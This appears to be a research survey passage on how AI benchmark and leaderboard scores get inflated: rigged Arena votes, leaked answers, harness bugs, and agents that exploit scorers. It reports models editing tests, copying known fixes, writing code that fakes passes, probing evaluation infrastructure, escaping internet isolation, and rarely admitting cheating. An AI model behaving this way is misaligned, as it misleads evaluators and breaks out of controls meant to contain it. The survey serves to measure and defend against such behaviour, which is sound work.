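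Checking voters would not stop a developer from entering copies of models, and honest votes on selected prompts would each look normal. Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving each group of prompts a fixed weight, so that a large number of Hungarian questions cannot dominate the result. To counter copies, they tested a version of Bradley–Terry that gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models. It cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81.

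### The platform in 2026

Arena has grown much larger and now reports more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes in total (Arena, 2026). According to Fleisig and colleagues, its main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, and in their tests the number of votes needed for an attack grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. If the leading models were as close as in the 2025 simulation, moving from second to first would now take about 2,000 votes instead of 696. Larger rankings are therefore harder to manipulate, but a ranking for a specialised skill, such as coding, may still have only about 100,000 votes.

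Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in September 2025 the platform began removing votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. The entry describes the problem as arbitrary voting and does not give the number of votes removed. In January 2026 the platform applied its filters more consistently, including the one for answers that reveal a model's identity, and the rankings changed very little. This suggests that the votes the older system missed were not distorting the rankings much, but votes that both systems missed could still be distorting them.

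Arena can correct a distortion once it knows the cause. In May 2026, it decided to count votes from the 10% of ordinary one-to-one chats that it had been turning into battles. It found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier part of the chat. It added a term for each effect to the Bradley–Terry fit to remove it from the ratings. Rigged votes are harder to correct this way because they are not labelled. Arena also reweights for how often each model appears, but this corrects an uneven choice of battles and leaves the false votes in them.

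### Human votes that a model wrote

Logins and CAPTCHAs can establish that a person controls an account, but that person may still let a language model choose the answer. This is a particular risk with paid raters and survey respondents, who can earn the same money in less time this way. Their votes are then recorded as human preferences but reflect the model's, even though nobody intends to promote a particular competitor.

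Careless human votes already distort rankings to some extent. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite a case study in which replacing 10% of arena votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Random votes push the win rate in every matchup towards 50%. Votes from a language model can be worse, because its errors tend to point in the same direction.

Suppose the airline pays its panel of raters, and those who read the replies prefer the new version 48% of the time. The other three in ten paste both replies into a chatbot that favors longer answers and picks the new version 65% of the time. The panel's result is 0.7 × 0.48 + 0.3 × 0.65, or about 53%, so the new version wins when it should have lost. Checking whether raters agree with each other would not help, because those who use the same chatbot will agree unusually often, and the airline might mistake them for its most careful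 workers.

Testers can't detect such votes from the stability of a ranking either. Huang, Shen and colleagues compared rankings based on human and model votes in Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, and found that neither kind was consistently more sensitive to the removal of a few votes. A better check is to include some pairs of answers where the chatbot's known preferences conflict with an obvious difference in quality, although a stronger chatbot would still choose the better answer in many of them.

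Model-written labels also weaken the statistical corrections for model judges, because those corrections rely on human labels being correct. In the earlier example, fresh random human labels corrected the airline's inflated pass rate from 49.5% to the true 40%. If raters had copied 30% of those labels from the same judge, the correction would shrink by 30% and the estimate would be about 43%. If they had copied all of them, there would be no disagreements with the judge to correct for, and the estimate would stay at 49.5%.

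## How do leaked answers and hints inflate an agent's score?

The injected signals described so far reached the human or automated grader. A signal can also reach the system under test, as when the refund agent finds a leaked answer online.

How much a leak matters depends on how often it happens and how much it helps. Let c be the share of tasks in which the agent receives the answer, a_leak its accuracy on those tasks with the answer, and a_clean its accuracy on the same tasks without it. The leak then raises the whole score by

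$$G = c\,(a_{\text{leak}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

An agent that would have solved the tasks anyway gains nothing from leaked answers, however many it finds. Reports of leaks often give only c or only the difference in brackets, and either can mislead on its own.

### Telling a model when to stop

A leaked signal can inflate a score without containing the answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, studied self-correction, in which a model answers a question, reviews its answer and answers again. Earlier studies had reported gains of about 7% on school arithmetic and 15% on common-sense questions, but they used the benchmark's correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The model revised only wrong answers, so it could never replace a right answer with a wrong one.

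Huang, Chen and colleagues ran the method with and without this signal, allowing up to two rounds of revision. GSM8K contains arithmetic problems, CommonSenseQA contains common-sense questions, and HotpotQA contains questions that require several facts.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised, correct answer decides when to stop | Revised twice, no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
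| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Revision raised accuracy in every row with the signal and lowered it in all the others. If a model starts with accuracy a, changes a share b of its right answers to wrong ones, and corrects a share f of its wrong answers, its new accuracy is a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f. The stopping signal sets b to zero, so revision cannot lower the score.

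Even guessing would do well under these rules. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a program that dropped each rejected answer and guessed among the rest would correct half of the initial mistakes in two rounds (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3). It would raise GPT-3.5's 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table, and GPT-4's 82.0% to 91.0%, above GPT-4's reported result. The reported gains on this benchmark are therefore very weak evidence that the models' reasoning improved.

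A second kind of hint came from the wording of the prompts. On CommonGen-Hard, a writing task with required content, an earlier study reported that self-correction raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. But that study's feedback prompt explained the task more fully than its first prompt. When Huang, Chen and colleagues put the fuller explanation in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

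Later researchers disagreed about whether models can correct themselves unaided. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues that they can. The models in the table date from 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but the problem with the stopping signal applies to newer models too. If the airline's harness let the refund agent retry until the script found the right refund, the agent would pass with one success in several attempts.

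### Answers supplied by the harness

A harness can also give an agent answers and hints. In a 2026 audit of agent transcripts, Stein and colleagues examined entries on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In one entry, the agent's instruction files contained expected answers and notes on why an earlier run had failed. Replacing the affected runs cut the score from 81.8% to about 71.7% and moved the entry from first place to fourteenth. In 415 of another entry's 429 runs, the agent could access the files used to verify its work, though these files may have affected the result in far fewer runs.

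Terminal-Bench's maintainers responded with a post about several entries, two of which seem to match these cases. QuantFlow, which makes an agent called Pilot, had uploaded each task's test folder while setting up the agent. The company told the maintainers this was an accidental leftover from its internal testing code. The maintainers removed the entry and invited QuantFlow to resubmit.

The other matching entry is ForgeCode, whose agent begins by writing itself an instruction file. The maintainers found that in several runs the agent had downloaded the solution from the internet and copied it into this file, and they set those runs' scores to zero. Such downloads could explain the expected answers that Stein and colleagues found, but notes on an earlier run's failure are harder to explain this way. The post includes no explanation from ForgeCode.

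In a third case, OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions inside the program of its agent, OB-1. The maintainers removed the entry, and the company apologised publicly. Under the maintainers' rules, a run scores zero if the agent looks up a solution, but the whole entry is removed if the submitter supplies information about specific tasks.

Stein and colleagues also found a leak in a harness for USACO, a set of 307 programming competition problems. The harness inserted full solutions to 107 of them, probably because of a retrieval bug. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares agents on several benchmarks, uses a USACO agent that retrieves material from a memory. If that memory contains the problem the agent is working on, a search for similar problems can return the solution to that problem.

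HAL's *USACO* leaderboard illustrates how much such a leak could matter. The agent solved 214 problems (69.7%) with GPT-5 and 83 (27.0%) with Gemini 2.0 Flash. If both runs included the same 107 solutions, GPT-5's score without them could be anywhere from 34.9%, if it needed every one, to 69.7%, if it needed none. Gemini would have failed at least 24 of those 107 problems despite having the solutions. A leak that reaches every model equally can therefore still favour the models that make better use of it.

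The leaderboard marks these results as verified, meaning that HAL's team reproduced them. Reproducing a result doesn't rule out a leak, because running the same harness again repeats the fault. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report such a fault in another case in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They discarded an agent's results on TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, after an automated review of transcripts revealed data leakage. The agent's prompt included worked examples, and they found the problem only after paying for the runs.

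Small oversights can also inflate scores. CAISI discovered that someone had accidentally left the solution to a Cybench security challenge in a configuration file, where agents found it.

### Answers found on the web

An agent with web access can find answers online even when the harness contains none. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark, including answers, from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. One agent calculated a wrong answer, found the official one and gave that instead.

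When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. NIST cites this figure without mentioning that only about 3.4% of the questions were affected. Even if the 15% means percentage points, the effect on the whole score is about half a point (0.034 × 15). That can still decide a close ranking, but it is much smaller than a 15% error. The true effect could be larger, because blocking one site leaves any copies elsewhere available.

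Questions with leaked answers may be easier or harder than the others, so it was important to retest the same questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the agents did no better on the leaked questions than on the rest. But blocking Hugging Face lowered Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on the leaked questions, which suggests that the leak had helped this agent answer questions it would otherwise have missed.

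Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied which kinds of leaks help an agent. They ran an open agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six sets of medical questions and distinguished between search results that point to a benchmark, pages that repeat a question, and pages that also give the answer. Only pages with the answer reliably helped. On MedQA, which uses questions from US medical licensing exams, the agent's current answer was right 8% of the time at the step where it found a leaked answer and 90% of the time one step later. The 8% is low partly because the researchers counted steps with no answer as wrong. Leaked answers also sometimes misled the agent at first, because websites listed the options in a different order.

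Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on a set of 149 HLE questions. This estimate seems too high. It appears to be the difference between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on questions where no search result pointed to a benchmark (20.8%). Those scores cover different sets of questions, and Wang and colleagues found that search results pointing to a benchmark don't reliably help. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which can account for at most two percentage points.

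Leaks were much more common on MedMCQA, an older benchmark based on Indian medical entrance exams. The agent found answers to 507 of 2,089 questions (24%) and got about 95% of these right. Web search raised its overall score from 72.5% to 87.3%. Leaks account for about five of those 15 points if, without the leaked answers, the agent would have got 72.5% of these questions right, matching its overall score without search. They account for about 2.5 points if it would have got 84% right, as it did on questions where search results pointed to a benchmark but revealed neither the question nor the answer. Most of the improvement probably came from ordinary research.

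Gemini Deep Research had an even higher leak rate, but its score had little room to rise. It visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, and it scored 97% with search off and 99% with search on.

Limiting an agent to reputable sources doesn't necessarily keep it from finding leaked answers. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search curated collections such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers on MedQA, but its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

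Evaluators can't turn off search in a benchmark like BrowseComp, which tests an agent's ability to search by asking questions that require long, persistent web searches. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records two corrections to the model's BrowseComp scores, made after an improved check found leaked solutions that the original had missed.

Anthropic corrected the two scores differently. For a single agent, it marked three affected answers as wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a team of agents, it blocked the leaking pages and reran the 11 affected questions. The team still answered eight correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered the score to about 85.9%, a drop nearly four times as large. Giving zero for every leaked answer, as Terminal-Bench does, may discourage cheating, but it can underestimate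 the agent's ability.

### Fixes in a project's history

Coding benchmarks in the SWE-bench family are especially prone to leaks because they use real bugs that people have already fixed. The harness gives the agent a copy of the software from before the fix, but that copy may include the project's later history, which contains the fix. The current version of the software is also usually online.

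In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe how leaked answers inflated a model's score at their company, Poolside. Over one weekend, the model, which was still in training, jumped by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro, to about 64%, which would have put it first on the public ranking. Its scores on other benchmarks didn't jump, and the team found that it was copying fixes from the project histories. When the team removed the later history, the model looked for the fixes on GitHub, where the projects are public. When the team blocked GitHub, it tried web archives and package registries, which distribute software libraries.

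Like Poolside's agent, Claude models read fixes from the history in SWE-Bench Pro, according to an audit by the company Datacurve that VentureBeat reported on in May 2026.

In CAISI's 2025 review of older runs, such successes were rare. Only OpenAI's o3 solved SWE-bench Verified tasks by reading newer code, and it did so in two of 498, though the review tool may have missed some cases.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026), a study from the coding company Cursor, reported much higher rates. A model reviewed 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-Bench Pro at its highest effort setting, with no information about which runs had passed. In 57% of the transcripts, Opus had found the accepted fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the project's history. Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful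 runs.

When Jain removed the history and restricted web access, Opus's score fell 14.1 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score (0.63 × 87.1). The much smaller drop implies that Opus could solve roughly three-quarters of those bugs without retrieving the fixes, similar to the eight out of 11 in Anthropic's rerun. The 63% figure therefore greatly overstates the inflation, although 14 points is still a large error.

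The 14 points could be too high or too low an estimate of the effect of leaks. The restrictions also removed legitimate help, such as online documentation, which would make the effect look larger. But Cursor still allowed access to package registries, and CAISI had seen o3 install a newer version of a library and read the fix there, so some leaks may have remained.

Leaks also changed the models' ranking. Jain compared 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark. The table shows five of them, with ranks calculated from the published scores.

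| Model and effort setting | Open access | Restricted access | Rank, open | Rank, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 79.0% | 75.2% | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.8% | 74.4% | 11 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 76.3% | 76.1% | 15 | 8 |

Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own model, so the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. Composer's score fell even further on SWE-Bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while Opus 4.6's fell by less than a point. NIST points out that loopholes disadvantage models that follow the evaluator's intentions. Opus 4.6 ranked seven places lower with open access than without it.

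The effect also depends on the prompt. Jain found that telling a model to work without stopping led it to try more often to find the fix. Sometimes the test environment triggered the search by accident. In one task, an agent tried to reproduce a bug in the program jq, but the installed copy already contained the fix. The agent concluded that someone had solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

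To keep agents from looking up leaked answers, Epoch AI deletes all repository history after the date of the bug report and runs the benchmark without network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Running offline works when everything a task needs can be installed in advance, but many agent tasks require a live connection.

### Where does legitimate help end?

CAISI counts information as contamination if it goes beyond what the evaluator intended and what would be available in the real situation that the test imitates. A programmer with a new bug can read documentation and study similar code, but can't look up a fix that hasn't been written yet. By this standard, an agent working on a SWE-bench task can read the manual, but looking up the fix is a leak.

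An agent's use of solutions to similar problems is harder to classify. In one Terminal-Bench task about path tracing, a method of producing realistic images, an agent found a small program on its author's website and drew on it without copying it directly. Adams and colleagues did not want to dismiss this as cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is an important engineering skill. Jain likewise accepts open access where the test is meant to measure how well an agent uses the material around it. When publishing such a score, the evaluator should explain what the agent had access to, so readers don't mistake the score for a measure of unaided problem-solving.

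Simulated users can also leak answers. In a customer-service test, a second language model can play the customer, following a script. Suppose the script for an airline test contains the passenger's story, the booking number and the correct refund, which is included so the simulated customer can end the conversation at the right point. A real passenger often wouldn't know the correct refund. If the simulated customer mentions the amount, it gives the agent the answer.

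The simulated customer could also leak the answer by rejecting every wrong offer and accepting the right one. If the airline has four possible refund amounts, an agent that offers them in random order will be right 25% of the time on its first offer and 75% of the time within three. This is the same stopping signal that inflated the self-correction results. Real customers also object, and an agent should respond to them, but some reject correct offers and others accept too little. The simulated customer's objections are realistic only if they are based on what a passenger would know or believe.

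A simulated customer may also treat agents unequally. Because it improvises its replies, it might reveal more to an agent that asks many questions. Drawing out facts a passenger would know is a useful skill, but the agent's score is inflated if its questions lead the simulated customer to reveal the contents of its script.

Tutoring-style tests give hints on purpose, to measure how well a system learns from help. Suppose the refund agent solves 100 of 200 requests unaided, 40 more after one hint and another 20 after a second. Its scores are 50%, 70% and 80%, and all three are valid if the airline states how many hints each one allowed. Comparing the 80% with a competitor's unaided 60% would be misleading, because the competitor did better without hints.

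The 40 extra successes after the first hint don't all show that the agent understood the hint, because receiving one also tells the agent that its first answer was wrong. The CommonSenseQA example shows how much that information alone can raise a score. The airline could measure this effect by giving the agent a second attempt and telling it only that the first one failed. If that produced 25 extra successes, the hint's content would account for only 15 of the 40.

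## How can a tested system alter the result that scores it?

An agent that finds no leaked answers can still raise its score if it can change what the scorer reads. Many scorers judge the agent's work indirectly, by running tests and then reading a signal of how they went, such as a report file, a line of printed output or an exit code (the number a program returns when it finishes, where zero normally means success). The signal is reliable only if nothing except the tests can produce it. When the agent's code runs in the same environment as the tests, it may be able to write the report, print the line or set the exit code itself.

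In their 2026 audit of agent transcripts, Stein and colleagues found a very simple fault in one checker. It looked only for the word "PASS", which the program under test had printed. A program that printed this word would be scored as successful whether or not it had passed the test.

The damage depends on how often an agent can alter a result and how often it does. Suppose an agent honestly solves a share s of its tasks. Let e be the share of the remaining tasks on which it could turn the result into a pass, and h how often it does so when it can. The score then rises by

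$$G = (1-s)\,e\,h$$

Suppose the refund agent can alter every result. If it honestly resolves 76% of requests and changes a tenth of its failures to successes, its score rises by 2.4 points. An agent that honestly resolves only 30% would gain 7 points from the same behaviour, because it has more failures to change. Altering results can also reverse a ranking. An agent that honestly resolves 72% and changes a fifth of its failures scores 77.6%, which puts it ahead of an honest agent at 76%.

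Researchers have mostly studied e and h separately. On many well-known benchmarks e is close to 1, while estimates of h range from 0 to 1.

### An audit of ten benchmarks

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark's scoring, to measure how exploitable benchmarks are. They first reviewed known incidents and sorted the causes into eight classes of flaw. The last column of the table lists the audited benchmarks where each flaw was a main reason the attack worked.

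| Flaw | What goes wrong | Main flaw in |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the scorer share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the scoring | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | MLE-bench, WebArena |
| Agent's text run as code | The scorer executes something the agent supplied | NetArena, AgentBench |
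| Injection into a model judge | The agent's answer influences the judge as an instruction would | None |
| Weak text matching | The scorer accepts an answer for containing the expected words | WebArena |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scorer skips a check or rewards something easier than the task | MLE-bench |
| Trust in untrusted output | The scorer relies on a report that the agent could have influenced | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
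| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not require | None |

The classes overlap. Wang and colleagues list SWE-bench Verified under trust in untrusted output, but also use it as their example of poor isolation. Both fit because the benchmark runs the agent's code and the tests in one environment, then accepts the resulting report as accurate. At least one of these two flaws is a main flaw in six of the ten benchmarks.

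BenchJack first reads the benchmark's code to find how the scoring works and where material from the agent reaches the scorer. It then goes through the eight classes, with help from conventional code-analysis tools, and records each flaw's location, severity and affected tasks. Finally, it builds an exploit and refines it to pass as many tasks as possible. The exploit has to run through the benchmark's official entry point, use only a default or minimal agent, and rely on information and actions available to a model during a normal run. Without these restrictions, the audit would show only that someone who controls the whole test can fake a result.

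The ten benchmarks contain 8,614 tasks and cover software engineering, machine learning, web browsing, desktop use and computer networks. On nine of them, the exploits achieved near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit scored below 90%. AgentBench combines several kinds of task, and the exploit passed all of its database tasks. Because the exploits solve nothing (s = 0) and always take the shortcut (h = 1), their scores directly estimate e.

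BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws, but this total is a poor guide to how exploitable the benchmarks are. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. One flaw in the shared scoring software can expose every task, while dozens of individually faulty tasks may barely change the exploit's score. Poor isolation was less common than several other flaws but tended to affect every task.

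The audit is weak evidence about injection into model judges. Such injection was never among the main flaws it found, but WebArena is the only audited benchmark that uses a model judge in its standard scoring.

A failed attack is also weak evidence that a benchmark is secure. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an earlier project by the same group. In April, that project's exploits scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks but only 73% on OSWorld. In the May study, OSWorld was among the nine benchmarks with near-perfect scores.

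### Patching the flaws

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair each benchmark. After one round of patches, almost all the original exploits stopped working. BenchJack then attacked the repaired benchmarks and often found new exploits. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

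The researchers continued with the four benchmarks that had held up best: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. They alternated attacks and patches for three rounds. The share of exploitable tasks, which started near 100% on most of the four, fell to under 10% on all of them and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

This is encouraging for those four benchmarks, but they were in the experiment because their first patches had worked, so it doesn't suggest that three more rounds would have fixed Terminal-Bench. A result of zero means only that BenchJack found no more exploits. Anthropic's Claude Code both attacked and repaired the benchmarks, so it may have missed the same flaws in both roles. The measure also doesn't show whether a repaired benchmark still accepts every honest solution.

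According to Wang and colleagues, the benchmarks that stayed broken need a different design, because no patch can separate an agent from a scorer that runs in the same process. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark published in November, was designed with this separation. Its verifier rebuilds the agent's program from source and runs it under an account that cannot write to the reward file or read the expected outputs. It also shuts down the agent's processes before computing the reward. If the tests fail to run, the agent gets zero.

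### From exploitable benchmarks to actual cheating

None of this shows that anyone obtained a published score by exploiting a benchmark. BenchJack's instructions were to get the highest score without doing the tasks, whereas developers normally tell agents to do them. Published scores also tend to be too low for an agent to have exploited a benchmark-wide flaw on every task, which would have brought its score close to 100%. An agent that scores 70% used such a flaw on some tasks at most. Testers can check whether it used the flaw at all by reading the transcripts or repeating the test on a repaired benchmark.

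*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) estimates how often models take shortcuts by giving them coding tasks they cannot pass honestly. The tasks come from existing benchmarks, but a language model changed the tests to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, a single test requires a wrong value, such as 5 when the specification says the function should return 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5.

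The instructions told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that passes has therefore almost always broken the instructions, so the pass rate serves as a cheating rate. In a few cases, an agent passes innocently by writing a solution flexible enough to satisfy both the specification and the wrong test.

One set of 349 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. On the one-off version of these, *ImpossibleBench* gives the following cheating rates:

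| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| o3 | 39% |

A second set had 103 shorter problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition-style programming tasks. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off versions. The shorter problems may have offered fewer excuses to cheat, but the agents also had no tools, so they could not edit the tests.

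Editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including writing code that recognised a test and returned the expected value. The cheating rates therefore combine feedback injection, in which an agent edits a test, with reward gaming, in which it writes code to pass a faulty test.

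Cheating rates also depend heavily on the setup. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, replacing a loose prompt with the strict one cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, and o3's from over 85% to 33%. A similar change had much less effect on the SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Letting agents end those tasks by asking for a human worked better, cutting GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. The OpenAI models apparently cheated in some cases because they had to keep submitting something.

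Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, though agents could still write code to suit them.

*ImpossibleBench* measures something closer to h under unusual pressure. Its percentages don't estimate how many passes on an ordinary benchmark are false, because most ordinary tests agree with their specification and a capable agent can often pass them honestly.

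### Why the rates disagree

Newer models still cheat on *ImpossibleBench*. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, and each cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks. But the same models cheated on at most 2% of tasks in EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking.

Roth and colleagues also planted the solution and the tests in a folder within each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of runs with no warning about shortcuts, in 15.9% with a general warning, and in none when told to avoid solution and test files. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 47.7% of runs without a warning and 59.8% with the general one. The rates without a warning probably include some innocent reading. Roth and colleagues describe a note telling agents to keep out of the folder, but the note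 they reproduce only explains what the folder contains. In one run, Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them.

Of the four models also tested on *ImpossibleBench*, GLM-5.2 cheated most often in this test and least often on *ImpossibleBench*. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), an earlier study with planted shortcuts in 21 games, likewise found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which gives agents tools, cheating rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. An evaluator therefore can't use a model's h from one test to correct its score on another.

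The effect of task difficulty on cheating also differs between tests. Agents cheated more on impossible tasks whose original versions were easy, perhaps because finding a shortcut through a complicated program also takes some understanding of it. In Roth and colleagues' test, agents cheated more on hard tasks, but the shortcut was a folder of answers, which is as easy to use on a hard task as on an easy one. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, also found more attempts to cheat on harder problems, and nearly every model searched for answers even though the environment contained none.

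### Attempts in real evaluations

The tests above were designed to tempt models, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, looked for cheating in evaluations it had designed to measure something else. In its cybersecurity tests, a model must find a hidden string, called a flag, by breaking into a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules that reaches the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. The definition does not require an intent to deceive.

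Every model that AISI tested for this attempted to cheat in some runs, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's figure comes from 67 of 475 runs, so its margin of error is about three percentage points. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't.

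AISI counted all attempts to cheat, including failed ones, and many did not involve altering a result. Common ones included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the test, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the language model that reviewed the transcripts may have missed cases. That is reasonable if the model's false alarms, which AISI worked to reduce, are rarer than its misses. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them, despite frequent attempts.

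Asking the models about cheating could not replace this work, because they did not reliably admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Opus 4.7 produced no written reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions.

AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and suspects that training methods matter more. Zhong and colleagues had found that more capable models generally cheated more, though the newer Claude models in their study cheated less than the older one. AISI's result is more relevant to ordinary evaluations, but it covers only five models from two companies.

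In AISI's most extreme case, a misconfigured task had no honest solution. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models in the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, largely to look up solutions.

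Cheating can also leave evaluators without a usable score, even when they detect it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. It exploited bugs in the test environment and used strategies the tasks did not allow.

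| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the attempts as failures is METR's standard method, but it can underrate a model, just as giving zero for leaked answers can. Discarding them avoids treating them as evidence of inability, but leaves no data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a model at this level. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

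## What happens when a distorted score guides the next version?

A wrong score does limited harm until someone acts on it. In an evaluation loop, developers use the score to choose which version to release, to rewrite a model's instructions or to train its successor. Correcting the score afterward does not fix the resulting system. If the airline learns in June that injected lines produced its 81%, its engineers will have been adjusting the agent to that score since January.

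### Choosing the best of several variants

Selection can distort a score even when every measurement is honest. Suppose a developer tests N equally good variants, each with a true score μ and a standard error σ, and keeps the one with the highest result. On average, that result is

$$E[\text{best score}] = \mu + c_N\,\sigma$$

where c_N is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. With a standard error of 10 points, the best of ten equally good variants will look about 15 points better than it is.

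The airline's result could have arisen this way. If an agent solves 76% of requests, its score on a sample of 200 has a standard error of about 3 points. If the airline had tested ten such agents, each on a different set of 200, the best would have scored about 81% on average.

Picking the top scorer favours a variant with an injected advantage, just as it favours a lucky one. Suppose the standard error is 10 points and one of the ten variants has a habit of phrasing that sways the judge and adds 10 points to its score. Its chance of coming first rises from 10% to about 34%. If the habit adds 20 points, the chance is about 67%. A retest on fresh data removes the luck, but the habit will raise the score again in any test with the same weakness. If that variant wins, the developer will probably build the next ten from it, and all of them will have the habit.

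In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used data on 2 million battles to examine this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena. They found that some companies tested many variants under anonymous labels and published the score of only one. Before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants in the main arena and 16 more in the image arena. Google had 10 in the main arena, and the researchers saw none from academic labs. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

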